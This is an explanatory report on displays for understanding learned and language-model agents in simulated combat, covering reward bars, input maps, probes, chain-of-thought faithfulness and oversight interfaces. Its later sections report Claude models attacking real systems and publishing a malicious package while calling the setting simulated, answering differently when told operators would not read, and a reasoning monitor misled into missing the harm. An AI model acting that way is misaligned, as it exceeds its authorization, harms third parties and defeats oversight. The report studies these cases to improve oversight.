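A tree shows when an agent will act but not what it hopes to gain. Reward bars can fill this gap. Many learned agents estimate a value, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. This is the total reward they expect to follow, usually with distant rewards counting for less. They then choose the action with the highest value. The single number gives no reason for the choice, but a developer can divide the reward into named types and train the agent to predict each type separately. The total is then the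 sum of the parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

A display can draw each part as a bar. The bars are faithful in one important respect, because the agent uses their sum to choose.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and input maps with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four objects on a map. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harming friends. The six reward types included damage to enemy forts and to friendly forts.

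To make the input maps, the software changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, removing a tank or altering an object's health by 30 per cent, and measured how much the predicted reward changed. It drew the object more brightly if the change was large. One group of participants saw these maps, another saw the reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing what it did and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

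People who had seen both displays gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. In separate analyses of each display, the benefit of reward bars was significant, and the benefit of input maps fell just short of significance. The displays also taught people different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the input maps.

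The reward bars exposed a fault that the agent's behaviour did not. The agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other choice, yet it often predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes chosen targets at random, and it still predicted these accidents after the random choices had stopped. Only eight people pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars. The 2006 test of TacAir-Soar's explanation panel did not include a fault of this kind.

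The displays did not consistently help people predict the agent's next move. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the people with neither display predicted correctly, so they needed little help. At three others, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. Some people with both displays tried to use everything they had seen, although a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

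### What an input map cannot settle

Other early tests of input maps were discouraging. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people predicted a Pac-Man player's moves no better with maps highlighting important objects than with plain screenshots. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used input maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommended treating a map as a source of ideas to test.

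A mistake by VPT shows why the test matters. VPT normally begins a game by chopping down a tree. Jucys and colleagues rearranged a scene so that a villager in brown clothes stood still beneath some tree leaves, and VPT punched the villager to death in about 30 per cent of runs. They concluded that it had mistaken the villager for a tree trunk. An input map could show that VPT's decision depended on the villager, but it would look much the same if VPT had recognised a person and attacked anyway.

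The same limitation would affect a display of the earlier invented intercept, in which a fighter mistakes a friendly bomber for an enemy. The map would highlight the bomber because its position guides the attack. The operator would still not know whether the fighter had misidentified the bomber or had learned to ignore the difference between friend and enemy. To find out, someone could replay the moment with the bomber clearly marked as friendly and see whether the fighter still attacked.

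*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses these maps to measure attention patterns in learned agents, instead of relying on a researcher's impression of a few pictures. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) applies a map to named inputs such as heading and distance to the target. A controller can see distance becoming more important as an aircraft nears its destination, which is easier to interpret than a bright patch of pixels.

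### Looking for faults in a StarCraft agent

Some learned agents do have something like a plan to display, because they search through possible futures before acting. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) describes the same Oregon State University group's studies of one such agent. It played a custom game made with the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two sides buy troops each round and try to destroy each other's bases. The agent had learned to predict the result of each purchase, and the display showed these predictions as a branching diagram. The current position was at the top, followed by five promising purchases, the enemy's best reply to each, and the expected results. The diagram then repeated these steps for the next round.

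Some people read more into the diagram than it contained. One of the 11 participants in the first study attributed the agent's purchases to "a whole game plan from the beginning". The agent's moves may have looked like such a plan, but it was looking only two rounds ahead. A display of this kind should therefore state clearly how far ahead the agent looks.

In a second study, with 22 people, some saw the whole diagram and others saw only the value the agent gave to each purchase. Those who saw only values mostly reported disagreements with the agent's strategy. Some of those who saw the whole diagram found errors in the agent's reasoning, because the diagram included predictions they could check. The whole-diagram group tended to find the task less mentally demanding (a median rating of 11, compared with 14.5 for the other group) but more frustrating (9, compared with 3).

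In a further study, the group tested whether the way people used the display mattered. All 65 participants saw the same explanations of an agent with ten known faults, and some also worked through an after-action review adapted for AI. At regular points in the review, they answered questions about what they expected to happen, what had happened, why, and what the agent should change.

| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
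|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The questions nearly tripled the share of faults people found, with no change to the display. This is good news for military exercises, where staff already hold such reviews. But even with the questions, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and more than four in five of their reports were false alarms.

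Researchers can measure such results only if they know where the faults are. In another study, Dodge's group deliberately altered a game-playing agent to make "mutant" versions, and asked ten people to rank six of them by quality. The participants did well overall but found it harder to tell apart agents of similar quality. Developers of simulated pilots could use the same method to learn how small a flaw instructors can detect with a given display.

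### Reading a plan from inside the network

A learned agent may also form plans without being designed to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found such plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had no built-in means of predicting the results of its moves.

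For each square of the board, one layer of the agent's network held 32 numbers. The researchers trained a probe to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probe scored each possible answer (up, down, left, right or never) with a weighted sum of the 32 numbers, and the highest-scoring answer was its prediction. The researchers trained it on 3,000 games, using the agent's later moves as the correct answers. They also trained probes to predict which squares the agent itself would step onto.

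When the answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though the routes sometimes had gaps and changed as the agent worked. In one example, the agent began with an obvious route, found that it was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move, which is consistent with the agent using the time to plan.

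A probe might still detect a pattern that plays no part in the agent's decisions. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the plan inside the network. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction to those at the start of the long one. When made in the network's final layer, these changes led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Similar changes made with random weights succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent, respectively.

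The experiment uses the same logic as Debrief's re-runs of TacAir-Soar's decisions, and it is strong evidence that the agent was using the plan the arrows showed. In principle, the method could give a learned pilot something like a goal display, with a route drawn ahead of the aircraft.

A simulated pilot would be harder to read than the puzzle player because, unlike that player, it could not see the whole situation. The most useful probe would detect pilot beliefs that might be false, such as the belief that a contact is hostile. Developers could train the probe on many encounters in which the pilot had identified aircraft correctly. If the pilot later mistook a friendly bomber for an enemy, its internal activity should resemble the activity for real enemies, and the probe should output "hostile". But an error in the probe could look like a mistake by the pilot. Developers also have to decide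 in advance which beliefs to look for, so a probe for "hostile" would not reveal that the pilot was responding to, say, the direction of the sun.

### Learned pilots and other opponents

Air-combat training already produces some of the ingredients for a display. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) builds its reward from three parts. The agent receives 1,000 points for winning and loses 1,000 for a defeat. It gains smaller rewards for pointing its nose at the enemy from a good distance, and pays a penalty when a missile is coming towards it. If a developer trained the agent to predict these parts separately, an instructor could compare them for two possible actions. The numbers here are invented:

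| Predicted reward | Press the attack | Turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the fight | +300 | +100 |
| Position | +40 | −20 |
| Missile threat | −400 | −50 |
| Total | −60 | +30 |

The instructor could see that the agent turned away because of the missile and would otherwise have attacked. The bar for the result would be less informative, because it would show that the agent expected to win more often by attacking, but not how it expected to win.

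In 2024, *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* used divided rewards of this kind to examine an agent's tactics across different combat situations. The results showed the agent's strengths and weaknesses, which developers could use to improve it. This kind of overview would suit staff choosing an opponent before an exercise. During the exercise, an instructor needs the bars for a single decision.

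Another simple display, for an agent made of several specialised networks, would show which network is in control. The AlphaDogfight agent that beat the F-16 pilot, for instance, chose among policies trained for different aspects of a fight. The display would correctly identify the active policy, but the policy's label could mislead viewers about its behaviour, because the label would describe what the developers had trained it to do. For example, a policy called "defensive" might have learned to win points by attacking.

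Much recent work judges learned pilots by their outward behaviour. In *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025), an agent won more than 75 per cent of its fights against people, and its flight paths closely matched human strategies. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that agents rewarded as a team developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. Neither result reveals much about why the agents acted as they did. VPT, for example, looked like an ordinary player when chopping wood, but stopped looking like one when someone put a villager under the leaves.

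Displays can also help before an opponent is used in an exercise. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) tracks simulated computer hackers as they learn, including sudden jumps in their prediction errors. The tracking exposed problems that the agents' scores did not, such as settling on one strategy too early. An opponent with that problem might score well in training and still be a poor choice for an exercise, because trainees could learn to beat its one strategy.

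### Correcting what the display reveals

A programmer who finds a bad rule in TacAir-Soar can rewrite it. There may be no single place to correct a learned agent, so developers often have to retrain it or restrict what it can do. Retraining may also change other behaviour, so the instructors would have to check the agent again.

Jucys and colleagues noticed that VPT usually gave attacking a probability of nearly 100 per cent when it stood in front of a real tree, so they blocked any attack to which it gave less than 99 per cent. In a preliminary trial with this restriction, VPT left the villager alone, chopped down a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig through the grass.

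## Forces driven by language models

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can play a simulated pilot or commander. Its decisions come from numerical weights, as VPT's do in Minecraft, but with each order it can also write in ordinary English what it has observed, how it interprets that and what it intends to do. A developer can easily display these sentences on an operator's screen, though it is much harder to establish that they describe what produced the order.

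### Orders in plain language

The company RTDynamics demonstrated pilots of this kind in October 2025, according to Halldale's *AI Agents Now Manage Fighter Formations in Simulation* (2025). Each fighter in the VR-Forces simulation had its own connection to a language model and its own record of past exchanges. Operators could therefore give looser orders than TacAir-Soar's radio templates allowed. An operator could send a formation to patrol at a particular waypoint, direction and altitude, divert it to fight, and later say only "resume CAP" (combat air patrol), and the agents would recall the details without being told again.

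An operator who gives a short order such as "resume CAP" can't tell which patrol the agents have stored. If the formation has flown two patrols that day, it may return to the wrong one unless the interface shows the full order first.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has connected language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US military uses widely. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a game with two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom can be a person or a model. The team also plans software that will interpret the players' actions and work out their motives. That makes sense for human players, because no program can read their reasoning, but for a model it would add a second account of its motives, inferred from its actions, that could be wrong in the same way as the explanations from TacAir-Soar's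 2006 panel.

Language models are attractive partly because they can take prose descriptions directly, which saves developers time. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an automated war game of the 1980s whose developers expected to spend most of 1984 turning prose descriptions into fewer than six models of how leaders escalate a conflict.

Language models can play a war game fluently and still get its procedures wrong. In November 2025 NATO's Joint Warfare Centre had language models play a complete war game without people. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". Someone who followed that game through the models' own account would have read a convincing story about moves that broke the rules. Later in the experiment, people played alongside the models, and compliance with the rules improved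 when staff supplied them in a structured format.

### From the battlefield to an order

A language-model agent works in a loop. Software describes the state of the simulation in text, adds the agent's instructions and memory, and sends everything to the model. The model writes some reasoning and an order. Other software converts the order into commands the simulation accepts, and the results go into a log for the next round.

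The agent in *RTSGameBench* (2026), a test of models that play strategy games, keeps a short-term log of events and a set of long-term notes. Before each decision, the model rewrites the notes to include the recent events and picks out what matters now. The software then clears the log, so the agent's only record of those events is its own summary. If a summary changes "probably hostile" to "hostile", the original entry is no longer there to show the doubt. A display meant to help people find mistakes should therefore keep the original log.

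The reasoning on the screen can also be older than the move it seems to explain. The same agent gives orders to groups of units, and simpler software runs each group until the next call to the model. If one group's attack collapses, the others may carry on as planned because the model has not been called since. In the agent that comes with *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test based on war games, the model chooses a general policy and ordinary rules do the planning. A complete explanation of a unit's move would have to include those rules.

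The best-documented interface that people have tried is an assistant built by the simulation company CAE. Price, Coutino and colleagues connected it to CAE's GESI simulation, as described in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025). The operator directed a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to protect a sensitive site from intruders and other threats, while the models only gave advice.

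| Step | What the software did | What the operator saw |
|---|---|---|
| State | GESI wrote each event to a log in plain text | A map, and a window of event messages |
| Reasoning | One model wrote a plan for the whole scenario at the start. A faster one turned it into a next step whenever the log changed. | Not the overall plan. Reasons for a step appeared on request. |
| Order | The faster model suggested a unit to send, within about ten seconds | The suggestion, in a text window. The operator gave the order on the map. |
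| Result | The unit reported what it had found or done | A new event message |
| Memory | A third model used the plan, the latest step and the conversation so far to answer questions | The answers |

Most of the suggestions looked sensible to the researchers, but some answers were false. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where the map showed water. It also confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. An operator could have caught the first mistake by looking at the map and the second by remembering the briefing.

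The assistant also had access to information it should not have had. The planning model's input included the scenario files, so an operator could ask what would happen next and get the right answer. A language model playing the enemy could gain the same unfair advantage and still give reasonable grounds for being in the right place. To expose this, a display would have to show the source of each belief, such as a radar contact, a radio message or a file.

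### Ten people and a window of text

Ten CAE employees with no military experience tried the system, each with and without the assistant. Some rounds were quiet, with five threats one after another, and others were busy, with fourteen threats, some at the same time.

| Average result | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, quiet rounds | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, busy rounds | 84% | 67% |
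| Threats resolved, quiet rounds | 80% | 76% |
| Threats resolved, busy rounds | 42% | 41% |
| Workload out of 100, quiet rounds | 39 | 51 |
| Workload out of 100, busy rounds | 66 | 71 |

Of these differences, only the drop in threats investigated with the assistant during busy rounds was statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and less time looking at the map and the event messages, which may explain the drop. They rarely questioned the advice and asked roughly one substantive question per round.

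The models in this trial are now old, and newer ones would probably invent fewer entrances. But fewer errors would not shorten the text, and people would still have to look away from the map to read it. Price and colleagues also suspect that the task was too simple for advice to help much. An operator supervising a dozen language-model pilots would have a greater need to know their reasons but even less time to read them.

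### Reasons that are easy to print

CAE also builds computer-generated forces, but it decided against letting a language model make their decisions during the exercise. Stensrud, Gibson and King (2025) write in *On-Demand Intelligent Agent Generation* that calling a model at every step would cost too much with hundreds or thousands of agents, and that it would be "nearly impossible" to explain why an agent chose an action.

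A language model can also be used before an exercise to program the behaviour of computer-generated forces. A planner describes the behaviour in plain language, for example that a fighter should approach any enemy within 20 kilometres, and the model writes it as a short program. A person reads the program, tries it in the simulation and corrects it. In a small test, eight agents that had to follow a procedure carried out an average of 76 per cent of the requested actions and conditions correctly, and two other agents averaged 93 per cent. Agents that failed to run counted as zero.

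This is somewhat less flexible, but it allows a faithful display. Because the program controls the aircraft, a panel that highlighted the active line would show the condition that triggered a turn, much as a goal stack does. The panel couldn't show whether the planner had asked for the right thing, and Stensrud and colleagues found that careless wording in the request caused some errors.

A live model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, can be read as an explanation of that answer, but tests of whether the text reflects what drove the answer have had mixed results. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews these tests, models given a hint in the question frequently follow it without mentioning it. A model may also keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. But the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it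 to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the comparison used one type of hint and one set of exam questions.

A language model acting as a pilot may need to write out its reasoning for some tactical decisions but not others. It probably needs written arithmetic to work out fuel for a long route. It may not need to write anything to decide whether a blip is hostile, and its explanation may come after the decision.

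*Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with their own statements, describes a way to check whether a model's answer depends on the facts its reasoning called decisive. The tester changes those facts in the question and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Debrief applied much the same test to TacAir-Soar's rules. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the tester needs many runs to tell a real effect from chance.

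### "It's simulated"

The best recent evidence on a written belief comes from four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

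Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value. In July it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

In one experiment, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies correctly judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its actions during the run.

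The investigators also replayed the run from two points with altered evidence. One was the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger signs there that the target was real, it wrote that this might be so in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way, although a display of its stated beliefs would have looked very different.

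So "I am doing this because it is simulated" was at best an incomplete reason. The belief had some influence, since Mythos 5 stopped pursuing its original route when a message stated flatly that the host was on the public internet, though doubt alone did not stop it. Even after that message, in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The result was different for an internal research model involved in another of the incidents, whose written beliefs strongly affected what it did next. Near the end of its run, the model recognised a real company and stopped its attack. When the investigators replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the surroundings were real, the model backed off every time, and when the sentence said they were simulated, it never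 did. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one changed the evidence and the other changed the reasoning, but they are a good argument for testing each agent separately instead of adopting a general rule about whether to trust such text.

### What a belief display would have had to show

A panel that displayed Mythos 5's stated belief would have shown its surroundings as simulated for nearly the whole run. Nobody would have objected, because the people who set up the test believed the same thing. Earlier displays of simulated pilots could compare the agent's beliefs with the simulation's true state. Here the official description was also wrong, so comparing the stated belief with it would have shown agreement. Detecting the error would have required an independent measurement, such as whether any traffic was leaving the test network.

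The panel also needed to show the evidence beside the model's belief. An operator who saw outputs that looked real under a heading that called them simulated might have doubted the heading. Software could check for such errors automatically by asking a fresh copy of the model whether each output was real or simulated, and flagging any answer that differed from the original model's belief. Before relying on this check, a developer would have to find out how often fresh copies mistake simulated outputs for real ones, since operators would soon stop reading a panel that raised an alarm in every harmless exercise.

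A history of the agent's stated beliefs would also have helped. The investigators paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 of roughly 1,880, and later to close to zero, although the evidence had not become weaker. It then jumped to about 40 per cent just after the software condensed the agent's memory to make room, which suggests that an agent's stated beliefs can depend on how its notes happen to summarise the past.

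Answers to such questions are not fully reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise. An operator who clicks on a simulated pilot and asks "Are you sure?" may get an answer that depends on who seems to be asking.

Anthropic also used tools that, like the probes in the Sokoban player, try to read the network's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, one tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. A display built on this tool would need its own warning about such errors.

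In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. It correctly identified the company as real in its reasoning, but assumed that the company was a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional one. The display would have had to show that assumption and its flimsy basis, as well as whether the model took the company to be real or simulated. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

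Software that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it as easily as a person can. One of Anthropic's monitors, designed to check such reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. It caught the other incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught this behaviour reliably.

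In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

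The confusion could also matter in military exercises. Those that use CAE's generated agents combine simulated forces with live aircraft and operational equipment, so an agent might have to tell which are simulated.

### Orders that wear off

Seeing a wrong belief is useful only if the operator can correct it, and a correction may not last. Anthropic's investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were permitted targets. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before its next action, in 55 per cent when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40 per cent when three did.

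The figures come from one model that was already well into a bad course of action, so they may not carry over to a simulated pilot. But an operator who tells a flight to leave a contact alone, and sees "understood, not engaging", could easily assume that the flight will keep obeying. RTDynamics' pilots can recall an order long after they receive it, but recalling an order doesn't ensure that they still follow it. The interface could repeat standing orders to the model before every decision, and show the operator which ones it had included.

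### Does a better display catch more errors?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent study of displays for supervising a language-model agent, although the agent used a browser to search the web and was not involved in combat. The paper reports three experiments, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

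In the first, people used the ordinary display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final answer was wrong in ten of twelve completed attempts. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The second experiment tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist gave the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People correctly judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each display had different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People's written explanations are more informative than these percentages,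 because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A tidy plan can likewise lead a human controller to accept a simulated commander's attack on the wrong hill.

For the last experiment, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of steps and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants compared this display with the ordinary one.

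| Average result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors somewhat sooner but did not clearly find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With twelve participants, the time saved could be due to chance. The extra confidence is more worrying, and a likely cause is that each requirement the agent had recorded as met got a green tick, even when the record was wrong. The same thing would happen if a panel for simulated pilots put a tick beside "target identified" because the pilot had written that it was.

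These people could also do the task themselves in a browser. Like the testers of TacAir-Soar's panel in 2006, they did not have to stop the agent in time.

For teams of agents, developers seem to have published more tools than measurements. *AgentGUI* (2026) lists several tools, including AGDebugger, which lets a person edit the messages in a team and restart it from an earlier point. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws an agent's work as a diagram with a branch for each helper it starts. In one example, two helpers investigated different designs, and the diagram marked three failures in the second branch, including a command that was too long to run. The software can mark failures like that because they produce an error message, which a false belief does not. *TraceView* (2026) labels the relations between an agent's steps. The five researchers who tried it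 found it useful for scanning a run, but this does not show that they caught mistakes sooner.

These diagrams don't address a problem that arises in fighter formations. RTDynamics' agents share their picture of the situation, so if one labels a friendly bomber as hostile, the rest may adopt the label. An operator would then see four pilots agree and might take that as confirmation. The display would need to show, beside each pilot's belief, whether that pilot had detected the aircraft or had only heard about it from another pilot.
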